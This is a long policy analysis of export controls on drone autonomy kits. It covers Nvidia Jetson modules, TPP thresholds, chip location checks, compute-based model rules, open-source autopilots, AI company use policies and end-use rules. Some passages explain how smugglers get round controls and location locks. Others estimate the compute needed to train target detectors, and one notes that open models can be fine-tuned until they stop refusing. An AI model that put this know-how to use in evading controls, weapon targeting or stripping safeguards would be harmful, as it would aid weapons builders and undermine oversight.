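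No public American prosecution appears to concern Jetsons sent to Russia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers cases about much more expensive equipment, including one that involves an inspection of 2,107 servers. A prosecutor with limited staff will sensibly choose a case like that over a case about a box of $249 kits.

Broader trade data suggest that the measures made evasion more expensive without stopping it. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of such battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below the pre-invasion level. American officials told Reuters in July 2024 that illicit chip flows had since slowed, after Washington began threatening foreign banks that handled the payments. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese sellers raised the prices of export-controlled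 goods by 87% for Russian buyers and by 9% for other buyers between 2021 and 2024.

That premium would raise the price of a 249-dollar kit to about 466 dollars. The extra 217 dollars is negligible on a Shahed, which costs tens of thousands of dollars. It matters more on a Molniya, but Russia has tested the module there despite the price.

### The TPP arithmetic

The main American entry for AI chips, 3A090, doesn't cover any Jetson. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as

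$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times b$$

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations in trillions per second and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because each of these operations is a multiplication followed by an addition. Chip makers normally count the two separately already, so the exporter can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length.

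First, though, he may have to halve the advertised figure. The rule requires the speed for dense matrices, in which the chip has to process every number. Nvidia's headline figures for Jetsons assume sparse matrices, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, and this doubles the apparent speed. The Orin NX, for example, has an advertised speed of up to 157 TOPS with eight-bit numbers, according to 凤凰网's *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Its TPP is therefore

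$$\frac{157}{2} \times 8 = 628.$$

The table applies the same method to Nvidia's other figures, such as the 275 TOPS advertised for the AGX Orin, the largest Orin module. Nvidia began selling the newer generation, Jetson Thor, in August 2025 and rates it in four-bit operations. The last two rows are ordinary gaming products for comparison.

| Product | Advertised speed | Dense TPP | Share of 4,800 |
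|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super | 67 TOPS, 8-bit, sparse | 268 | 6% |
| Orin NX | 157 TOPS, 8-bit, sparse | 628 | 13% |
| AGX Orin | 275 TOPS, 8-bit, sparse | 1,100 | 23% |
| Thor T4000 | 1,200 TOPS, 4-bit, sparse | 2,400 | 50% |
| Thor T5000 | 2,070 TOPS, 4-bit, sparse | 4,140 | 86% |
| PlayStation 5 | 10.3 TOPS, 32-bit, dense | 329 | 7% |
| GeForce RTX 4060 graphics card | 242 TOPS, 8-bit, sparse | 968 | 20% |

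For Thor, the sparse-matrix convention decides the result. Without the halving, the T5000 would score 8,280 and need a licence for many countries.

BIS set the thresholds in October 2023. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the strictest class whatever its size. To stop companies from selling several small chips in place of one big one, BIS also set lower thresholds that depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the strictest class if its density is at least 5.92. A second class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

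All the Orin modules have a TPP below 1,600, so their density makes no difference. Thor's T5000 and T4000 would both fall into one of the two classes on performance and density, whatever the true area of their chips. The largest single chip that today's machines can print is about 850 square millimetres, so the T5000's density is at least 4,140 / 850, or about 4.9, and the T4000's is at least about 2.8. Both are exempt because a note to the entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

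Thor's exemption thus depends on what Nvidia made it for, much as the release from "specially designed" does for other kit parts. The exemption may not last another generation, since a successor only 16% faster than the T5000 would lose it by reaching the main threshold, a TPP of 4,800. The modules in Russian weapons have so far all been Orins or older types. Orin is much further below that threshold, and the smallest Orin has a TPP about one-eighteenth of it.

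Chips well above the export-control threshold also reach Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (November 2026) identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, at least one of them with stock from Malaysia. That month BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement does not cover Jetson modules, even those shipped through Thailand, one of the transit countries in Yle's records.

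### A lower threshold

US export control entry 3A991 already has a low enough threshold, starting at 8 TOPS, but it requires a licence only for embargoed countries and certain military buyers. When a distributor in Shenzhen sells a hundred Jetson modules to a trader in Dubai, the sale is usually legal, and the crime occurs only when someone sends them on to Russia. The best argument for lowering the threshold in the main entry is that the first sale would then require a licence. An official could ask who the trader is and why he wants the modules, and there would be a record of him if they later turned up in wreckage.

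A lower threshold would also cover many consumer products. To include the AGX Orin, BIS would have to set it at 1,100 or lower, which would also cover many mid-range graphics cards. A threshold of 600 would add the Orin NX and the RTX 4060, one of the most common graphics cards in home computers. To include the developer kit that Ukraine found in the Shahed, the threshold would have to be 268 or lower, which would also cover a 2020 PlayStation. BIS could exempt games consoles and graphics cards by name, but engineers could then buy those products to avoid needing a licence. A graphics card would not fit in a small drone, though, because it is much heavier and uses far more power than a Jetson.

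Among buyers, makers of civilian machines have the most to lose. When Nvidia launched the AGX Orin, more than 30 companies announced products based on it, including a dozen Taiwanese suppliers of cameras, sensors and other hardware. Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands of Orin-family units a year, perhaps millions. If it sells 500,000 and the average order is for 50, that makes 10,000 orders a year. If each order needed a licence, BIS would have to process a quarter more applications than the roughly 40,000 it already handles. Almost all of the new applications would come from robot makers, factories and universities.

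Russia needs few modules compared with the size of this trade. Ten thousand would be 2% of a year's sales at that rate, and they needn't be new. Nvidia acknowledges that many resellers sell second-hand Orins, and no licence requirement can now control the units sold since 2023, which are in effect a stock held by hobbyists and schools.

Russian engineers could also manage with less computing power. A small object detector, like those in security cameras, needs under 10 billion operations to process one image. At 30 images a second, that is under 0.3 trillion operations a second, or a TPP of under 2.4 with eight-bit numbers. No chip runs at its theoretical peak, but even one that used only a tenth of its capacity would need a TPP of under 24. The TFL-1 costs no more than 100 dollars, so it can hardly contain a 249-dollar Nvidia kit, and its makers must already be using something weaker. Matching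 terrain images and recognising many kinds of target takes more computing power, which is probably one reason the Molniya carries a Jetson.

### Chinese substitutes

China makes its own chips for the same civilian markets. Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company, sells the Journey 5, a driver-assistance processor advertised at 128 TOPS. If that is a dense eight-bit figure, its TPP is 1,024, close to the AGX Orin's. Boards with a tenth of that speed are cheap and common. An American licence requirement for Jetsons would push some legitimate customers toward these products, and Russia's suppliers would switch to them too.

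Yet Russian designers have kept choosing Nvidia, even though it is under embargo and Chinese chips are not. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine takes this as evidence that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, but it doesn't show that Chinese parts would fail. Designers probably choose the Jetson for its software. Nvidia has spent years on tools that let a student get a vision model running in an afternoon, and thousands of engineers already know them. Moving to another chip means converting the models and testing them again, which might take a good team several months. A control that forced Russia to switch during the war would be of some use, but it could cause that delay only once.

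The V2U's Nvidia Jetson module is mounted on a board from the Chinese company Leetop, and UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian intelligence named two other Chinese companies, Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology, among the main suppliers of the drone's parts. Russian designers already depend on Chinese firms for much of the electronics around the Nvidia module. If they also stopped using Nvidia modules, American officials would lose what legal control they have over the supply chain, and investigators would lose the serial numbers that now help them trace it.

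### Location checks

The other remedy is to equip chips to help verify their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require this for controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. As drafted, it covers only chips and computers in the advanced classes, so it leaves out the Jetson Orin.

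The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

$$d = 100 \times t \ \text{km}$$

away. A reply from a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 km of it. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so he can't make a distant chip look nearby unless he extracts its key.

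This suits data centres, where chips stay in one place, are always online, and cost so much that the check adds almost nothing to the price. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its data-centre customers. The company opposes compulsory mechanisms, especially any that could switch a chip off, and argues that hackers would exploit them. Such mechanisms could also drive customers away. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, had tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia said it had none.

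A Molniya with no antenna can't respond to a server's check, so the check would affect it only if modules stopped working after too long offline. That could also disable the machines of many civilian users who are offline by choice or necessity. A harvester may work beyond mobile coverage, and a factory may keep its cameras off the internet for security.

A single check when the owner first switches on the module would be easier for honest users, but a trader in Dubai could complete it before posting the module to Russia. A renewable permit would cause the smuggler more trouble. If every Jetson needed a new permit every 90 days, the module in the S-71M, which was made in March 2025 and found in wreckage in the summer of 2026, might have needed several renewals. Someone would have had to do the last one outside Russia shortly before the missile was launched, or else defeat the lock. But an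 attack drone needs its module for only one flight, so a smuggler who moved stock quickly could renew the permits in a third country and leave his customer weeks to use them. The customer would also have the hardware and as much time as he liked to look for a way around the lock, and each module he failed to unlock would cost him only a few hundred dollars.

The measurement is also too imprecise for this war. Internet connections often take indirect routes that add several milliseconds, and each extra millisecond widens the possible distance by 100 km. Russian-held Donetsk and Ukrainian-held Dnipro are about 200 km apart, so a check with a 2-millisecond error could not distinguish a Russian drone workshop from a Ukrainian one.

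## Training-compute and model-weight rules applied to drone software

A Jetson can't recognise a propane tank until someone loads a trained model onto it. A government that can't keep small computers out of an enemy's workshops might try to control the models instead. Since 2024, the United States and the European Union have both written rules for AI models that are triggered by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Officials had the largest general-purpose models in mind, the kind behind chatbots.

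### The American control on model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker's knowledge. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the weights of the largest models to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, if their makers kept the weights private. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, except to 18 close partners such as Germany and Japan. By default, officials would have refused licences for all other countries.

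BIS chose compute as a rough stand-in for what a model can do. It thought a control on smaller models "would be ineffective", because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It also exempted every model whose weights the maker had published. Developers could train published weights further, by up to 2 × 10^25 operations and in some cases more, and the result would stay exempt.

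BIS never enforced the control. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

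### The European threshold and the military exclusion

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which still has this threshold. The European Commission can change it as the technology develops.

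The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

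These rules do not cover a target detector on an attack drone, for two reasons. First, the duties apply only to general-purpose models, and a detector does only one task. The Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do many different tasks, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Second, the Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies this exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law already governs armed forces.

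Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers some general models. If a European company sells the same model to banks and to an army, it still has duties for the model, but the Act doesn't apply to the army's drone. The Act also doesn't restrict exports as such, and a Russian drone maker that sells nothing in the EU has no duties under it.

### Rented chips in overseas data centres

A developer who can't import advanced chips can rent time on them in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So export controls did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting a Chinese company time on a chip the company couldn't buy.

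A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP in total to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

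Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centres count together, and that the rule also applies when an owner starts using existing chips for this purpose. Data centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule is in force, but its details may change because BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

Because TPP includes the bit length, dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed with the 16-bit numbers common in training:

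$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} = 750{,}000 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Chips rarely run at peak speed in training. At a third of that speed, a data centre at the limit would perform 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second and take nearly 13 years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading general-purpose model.

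### How much computing a target detector takes

Developers can estimate the training compute of an image model by multiplying the cost of one image by the number of times the computer processes an image. To learn from a picture, the computer runs it through the model once and then works backwards to see how each weight should change. The backward step costs about twice as much as the forward one, which gives a factor of 3:

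$$\text{training compute} \approx 3 \times f \times n \times e$$

Here *f* is the number of operations the model needs for one image, *n* is the number of images and *e* is the number of epochs, or full passes through the collection.

YOLOv8n, the smallest of a popular family of free object detectors, needs about 9 billion operations per image. Its maker, the company Ultralytics, trained it on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with about 118,000 training images. With 500 epochs, the estimate is

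$$3 \times 9 \times 10^{9} \times 118{,}000 \times 500 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{18}.$$

That is about 63 million times below the former American threshold of 10^26 operations and 6 million times below the European one. Developers usually train a model many times while they adjust its settings, but even a hundred full runs would total more than 600,000 times less than the American threshold.

A team that wants to recognise military vehicles can download a trained detector and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of the team's own pictures. Fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures for 100 epochs takes about 1.4 × 10^16 operations, less than 1% of the number used in the original training.

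The table compares these jobs with two well-known language models and the two legal thresholds. A standard estimate of a language model's training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The last column shows how long each job would take in a data centre at the November limit, running at a third of its peak speed.

| Training job or threshold | Operations | Time at the limit |
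|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small detector | 1.4 × 10^16 | Under a tenth of a second |
| Training the detector from scratch | 1.6 × 10^18 | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 7 × 10^23 | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 15 months |
| Former US threshold | 10^26 | 13 years |

On paper, a Chinese drone company that stayed under the limit could train more than 13,000 detectors a day from scratch. But it wouldn't need a data centre to train one. An RTX 4060, a common gaming card with a TPP of about 970, peaks at about 60 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a tenth of that speed, it would train the detector from scratch in about three days and fine-tune it in under forty minutes.

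### Why nobody could set the threshold that low

A threshold that included the detector would have to be near 10^18 operations. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current AI boom, took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations in 2012, and a graduate student did it on two gaming cards. A licence requirement at 10^18 would cover a large share of the image models that students, hospitals and factories have trained since then. BIS declined to go below 10^26 because smaller models were already widely available, and that reason applies far more strongly to detectors.

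Officials also have some chance of noticing a large training run. A run of 10^26 operations needs thousands of advanced chips for months, along with a big building, a power contract and a supplier who knows the customer. A developer can train an object detector at home on a gaming computer. The finished weights of YOLOv8n take up about 6 megabytes, which is small enough to email.

Even if officials could enforce such a low threshold, it would not pick out dangerous models. BIS justified using compute on the grounds that, for a given type of model, more training generally means better performance. That reasoning is little help in comparing models of different types, or two models of the same type with different purposes. A detector for everyday objects and a version fine-tuned to find tanks differ by less than 1% in total compute, so they would almost certainly fall on the same side of any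 threshold.

### Published software and the June 2025 strike

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into the country in lorries. The drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for hobbyists, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's founders, said he had launched it from his basement 18 years earlier. The article says the strike wiped out a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers, a figure close to Ukraine's own. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of about 20 aircraft hit and 10 destroyed.

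ArduPilot handled the drones' navigation and let them continue along their paths on their own, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Holding a course is different from recognising a target, but a kit that replaces a pilot needs this software, and its developers offer free versions for aeroplanes, helicopters, boats and ground vehicles.

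American dual-use controls don't apply to ArduPilot. Under section 734.7 of the US export regulations, published software is outside BIS's authority, and posting software on a public website where anyone may download and share it counts as publishing. The loosening of drone software controls in August 2026 therefore made no difference to it. The Wassenaar and MTCR lists have similar exemptions, so contributors in Germany or Australia are in much the same position.

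The exemption exists partly because officials can't license something that people in every country already have. In the United States, the Constitution is also an obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which are lists of numbers that no person can read.

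If an American company changes ArduPilot and keeps its version private, the exemption does not apply to that version, and an entry on the control list may cover it. An American engineer who helps a foreign army build ArduPilot into an armed drone may need the State Department's permission, because its rules cover assistance with weapons as well as the weapons themselves. ArduPilot's developers pledge not to help anyone arm a vehicle that uses it, but the program's open-source licence lets anyone use it for any purpose.

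BIS has also narrowed the exemption once, for gun files. Since 2020 it has required a licence to post certain files online if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver. A similar exception could cover weights trained to guide a weapon. The gun rule gives a developer in the United States a reason not to post, but it can't remove copies made before it or those on foreign websites.

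### Licensing weapon-specific weights and datasets

Officials could instead list model weights by function, as they already do with swarming software. A model trained on battlefield footage to tell a howitzer from a plywood decoy, for example, has few civilian uses. If a company builds such weights into a military drone, existing rules probably cover them as software specially designed for it. A separate entry would make this clearer and would also cover weights or labelled footage sold without a drone.

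Such a control is easiest to justify for large military datasets. Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that collects video from drone crews, had gathered 2 million hours of footage by December 2024. No small team could collect that much, and the footage shows vehicles in bad weather, under nets and as they are hit. A compute threshold would not reflect the value of this data at all, because a small detector processing one frame per second of video could make a full pass through the archive with about 2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the old American threshold.

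Governments already keep most such data to themselves, however, and they don't need an export list to refuse to share it. Licensing would matter mainly if they gave the footage to private companies, which might then sell models trained on it to foreign customers.

Small teams can also manage with much less data. Chatham House cites reports that Ukraine prepared its June 2025 strike by training AI on old Russian aircraft in museums, so that the drones would hit the bombers' weak points. The reports are unconfirmed, but the method is plausible because Russia's bombers come in a few types with well-known shapes and were parked in the open. A licensing requirement for datasets can't stop people from photographing aircraft in museums, and both armies post strike videos online every day.

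Fine-tuning weakens the control further. A developer can download a published detector, which is exempt, and fine-tune it for the weapon on his own computer in under an hour. If he does this in the country that will use the weapon, no weapon-specific file crosses a border.

An entry would also be hard to word. Weights that recognise military aircraft are useful to the analysts who counted China's J-6s in satellite images, and weights that recognise shells and mines help people clear them. An entry for weights that recognise listed weapons would require licences for all of this work. An entry only for weights specially designed to steer a munition would leave out the detector, which a general tracking program could use to steer the munition.

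The companies most likely to apply for licences are those that sell finished kits to foreign governments, and they usually deal with export officials already. Controls on their model weights could still be useful after a sale, because the models need regular retraining to keep up with the enemy. If every updated model needed approval, the exporting government could refuse updates to a buyer that misused the kits, and those kits would gradually get worse at finding targets. But a buyer with its own engineers and footage could retrain the models without the supplier.

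### Use policies of AI companies

General-purpose models that write code could also speed up the work of fitting software to a particular airframe, camera and computer, which is much of the labour in a kit. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can read the requests, refuse them and close the customer's account.

Export law leaves most control over the use of hosted AI models to the companies that offer them. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, even when it briefly controlled model weights. It had also long held that no export takes place when a foreign customer uses ordinary commercial software on an American server, as long as the customer can't download the program and receives no controlled technology. The November rule narrowed that position only for large amounts of computing power.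 Unless sanctions or another rule covers the customer, the company's own use policy is often the only check on what the customer asks the model to write.

OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids customers from using its services to develop weapons, including conventional ones. Such a policy has some advantages over a control list. It applies in every country the company serves, and the company can change it in a day. Staff may also see a pattern that a customs officer would not, such as one account asking about flight controls, then target recognition, then fuzes.

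Individual requests are usually harder to judge. Code that keeps a cyclist in the center of the camera frame is useful for both filming and attack, and the person asking has no reason to mention a warhead. A company that refused all such requests would turn away most of the civilian drone industry. A use policy therefore has the same weakness as an end-use control, because it depends on knowing what the customer intends.

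Companies also make exceptions for customers they approve of. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and that December announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, on defences against drones. OpenAI can do this and still refuse to help unknown customers build weapons, but it is then choosing which side to help, much as a licensing office does.

These checks don't apply to open-weight models. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at a People's Liberation Army institute, had adapted an early Llama model into a military intelligence tool. Meta called the use unauthorised but couldn't switch the model off, because the researchers had their own copy. Users can also fine-tune an open model until it stops refusing requests, and BIS gave the ease of removing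 safeguards as one reason for controlling weights.

Use policies probably matter most for amateurs who have no engineer and no computer large enough to run a strong open model. They matter much less in the war in Ukraine, where engineers on both sides started from open-source vision software and a refusal from one company's chatbot would delay them by an afternoon.

### Larger models and swarms

A vision-language model takes both pictures and written instructions, so an operator could in principle tell a drone to find the fuel lorry beside the hangar without first training the model on that lorry. That would weaken the case for licensing datasets, since the model would already recognise most of what an attacker cares about. Training the model would also take far more compute than training a detector, which might seem to bring it within reach of the compute thresholds.

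Memory limits the size of a model that a small drone can carry. The Jetson Orin Nano has 8 gigabytes. If each parameter takes up four bits, a heavily compressed format, the module can hold at most 16 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. The six-operations rule then shows how much data it would take to train such a model up to the old American threshold:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 16 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{15} \text{ tokens}$$

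That is about 70 times the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. Reaching the EU's threshold would take about seven times as many tokens as Llama 3, which is more plausible, but the military exclusion would still apply to the drone. Small models also improve by learning from the answers of larger ones, which takes a modest amount of compute. Controlling the larger model's weights would not prevent this if the model's maker sold access to it.

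Armies could run larger models on the ground to plan routes or search drone video for targets. Controls on chips and weights have more effect on these models because they need data-centre hardware. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, and the table's estimate of its training compute is below both thresholds. In January 2025, BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A revived American control at that level could deny a foreign army only the advantage of the best closed models over the best published ones.

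A model on the ground can steer a drone only while the link between them holds. Over a fibre-optic cable, a large model at the launch point could process the drone's video and steer it until impact, so the spread of cable drones in Ukraine makes large ground-based models more useful for strikes than they would be over radio.

Swarm software may take little compute to train. In 2023 a University of Zurich team reported in *Nature* that its racing drone had beaten human champions. Training the flight program for that single drone in simulation took 50 minutes on one workstation. If training time grew in proportion to the number of drones, a swarm of 100 would take the same machine about three and a half days. Coordination probably requires more compute than that, but even a thousand times as much would be far below any threshold that governments have used.

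The US Munitions List covers swarming software based on what it does, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The State Department can therefore stop an American company from exporting a swarm program that is too small for any compute rule to cover. But universities in many countries publish research on drone coordination, and the list's controls largely exclude information in the public domain. A foreign army's engineers can start from those papers and train a swarm program themselves.

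## Proposals to control the kit, the buyer and the old stockpile

Rules on chips, training compute and model weights miss most autonomy kits, because the parts are ordinary and the models are small. Governments could instead control the kit as a product, its buyer, or the old machine it goes into, and they have tried a version of each.

### Widening the conversion clause

The conversion clause in the eCFR covers only kits for crewed aircraft and airships, and the simplest amendment would add vehicles and vessels. The clause would then cover a kit that drives a tractor with nobody aboard, but none of the target-tracking modules used in Ukraine, because the quadcopters that carry them are already uncrewed. Adding drones to the list wouldn't help, because the clause applies only to kits that convert something crewed into something uncrewed.

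An entry that covers both would have to describe what a kit does. The MTCR partners have already written one such entry, which applies regardless of range. In 2003 Gormley and Speier described a draft that covered drones with more than 20 litres of spray capacity that could fly autonomously or out of the operator's sight. The partners later adopted such a rule, according to *UAV Export Controls and Regulatory Challenges* (2015), a working group report from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The draft exempted drones that could take various payloads but came without a sprayer, so a buyer could buy the drone from one company and the sprayer from another.

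Gormley and Speier also wanted the MTCR to cover flight controls for converting crewed aircraft, decoys that help a drone get past defences, and more of the jet engines that are exempt because they are for crewed aircraft. No government appears to have publicly proposed an entry for autonomy kits of every kind. Suppose one did, and the entry covered any add-on that can steer a finished machine without an operator's commands and can also do at least one of the following:

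- steer the machine into a moving object
- navigate beyond the operator's sight with no satellite or radio signal
- replace a crew member who would otherwise have to be aboard

The table tests this wording on four weapons and civil products from earlier sections and on three additional civil products. Hovermap, a laser scanner from the Australian company Emesent, lets an ordinary drone fly itself through a mine tunnel.

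| Add-on | Steers into a moving object | Navigates without signals | Replaces the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-tracking module for an FPV drone | Yes | No | No |
| Satellite-guided bomb kit | No | Yes, less accurately | No |
| J-6 conversion | No | Yes, over land | Yes |
| Kodiak's system for lorries | No | Probably | Yes |
| Hovermap | No | Yes | No |
| Driverless tractor kit | No | No | Yes |
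| Tractor auto-steering, farmer in the cab | No | No | No |

The entry would not cover ordinary farm auto-steering, which American farmers use on more than half the land planted with corn and soybeans. But it would cover the driverless tractor, the mine scanner and the lorry along with the weapons. If officials required two of the three functions, the entry would no longer cover the tractor and the scanner, but it would also exclude the bomb kits and the tracking modules, the weapon kits that armies use in the greatest numbers. It would still cover the J-6 conversion and probably the lorry.

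Limiting the entry to kits that steer into moving objects would exclude nearly all civil products, but also the bomb kits and the J-6. A seller could avoid the control by shipping software that follows an object at a distance and leaving the customer to change that distance.

Even a well-drafted control-list entry would mostly affect honest sellers. Suppose companies export 200,000 covered add-ons a year, 200 of which go to weapons workshops. If officials recognise 90% of those 200 and wrongly refuse 2% of the rest, they would block 180 sales to weapons workshops and nearly 4,000 legitimate sales.

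### Kits sold in pieces

Listing a complete kit as a controlled item gives sellers a reason to ship it in parts. American law lets exporters send small orders of some controlled goods to friendly countries without a licence, but they may not split a large order to qualify. A kit entry could similarly treat a camera, a computer, servo motors and software as one item if the same company sends them all to the same buyer within a year.

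That would stop a lazy seller, but a buyer could avoid it by ordering from five companies, since none would know about the other four. The Stimson Center cites a more basic objection from a US government audit, that the Wassenaar lists omit some technologies critical to foreign drone programmes, but these are hard to control because they have other commercial uses.

A buyer who can't get a finished kit has to do the engineering himself. Iraq's failure with the L-29 shows how hard that could be in the 1990s. Free autopilot software has since made much of this work unnecessary, though fitting it to a fifty-year-old fighter still takes a skilled team. A control on finished kits therefore delays a poor army or an armed group much more than it delays Russia or Ukraine.

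### What the regimes can agree with Russia inside

A new Wassenaar entry needs the consent of every member, including Russia. Russia vetoed several additions to the lists in 2025, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Members of both Wassenaar and the MTCR still made small updates. The Wassenaar updates announced in December 2025 included clearer entries for parachutes and paragliders, seabed survey equipment and ceramic composites.

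An entry for autonomy kits would be a much larger change. Members needed almost three years to adopt the conversion clause in the early 2000s, when Russia was cooperating. Russia is now a likely opponent, and so is Ukraine, which belongs to both regimes and whose companies want to sell their kits abroad.

Russia also obstructs new members, according to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). In January 2024, US and EU officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls a regime without Russia "Wassenaar minus one". No member can be expelled without consensus, so the others have started to write controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States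 added controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, with easier terms for countries that adopted matching rules. The EU followed a year later. Governments that want a control-list entry for autonomy kits could take the same route.

A smaller group would also have less reach. Israel makes some of the world's best guidance kits and has never belonged to Wassenaar. China makes most of the ordinary parts and has never applied to join, according to a diplomatic source in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). According to the same article, China's advanced technology could make the lists increasingly irrelevant. Supporters of a smaller group can answer that its members still make many of the best sensors and the most popular edge modules, and that matching rules would at least stop a buyer refused in one European country from buying in another.

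### What a seller has to know

End-use controls avoid the problem of describing a kit, because a licence requirement can apply to any part if the seller knows what it is for. BIS says that "know" in the American rules includes "reason to know". One of the warning signs it lists is an order from a small bakery for sophisticated computers.

The United States has one end-use rule for missiles and drones, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, and another for armed forces, in BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. The military rule requires a licence for any item if the seller knows that it is for the armed forces or weapons of Russia or Belarus. For China and several other countries, it covers only items on a published list.

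The table shows how the two rules would treat an ordinary servo motor that is not on any control list, if the American seller knows what it will be used for.

| Purpose | Missile and drone rule | Military rule |
|---|---|---|
| Russian attack drone, 20 km range | No licence | Licence |
| Chinese army attack drone, 20 km range | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese army drone, range unknown | Licence | No licence |
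| Chinese J-6 drone | Licence | No licence |
| Azerbaijani An-2 drone | No licence | No licence |

The missile and drone rule is stricter on a seller who can't find out a drone's range than on one who knows it is short. Azerbaijan falls outside both rules because it is on neither list of countries, even though an uncrewed An-2 exceeds the MTCR's strictest threshold.

In July 2024 BIS proposed closing part of this gap by requiring a licence for any item going to the armed forces of any country under a US arms embargo. It already requires one for any item going to Chinese military intelligence, under its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The wider proposal seems to have stalled, since Wilson Sonsini still listed only a handful of countries in August 2026.

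BIS extended the military rule to cheap civil drones that month. Wilson Sonsini suggests that sellers ask customers for signed end-use certificates. A certificate mainly helps to prosecute a buyer who lied and can be found.

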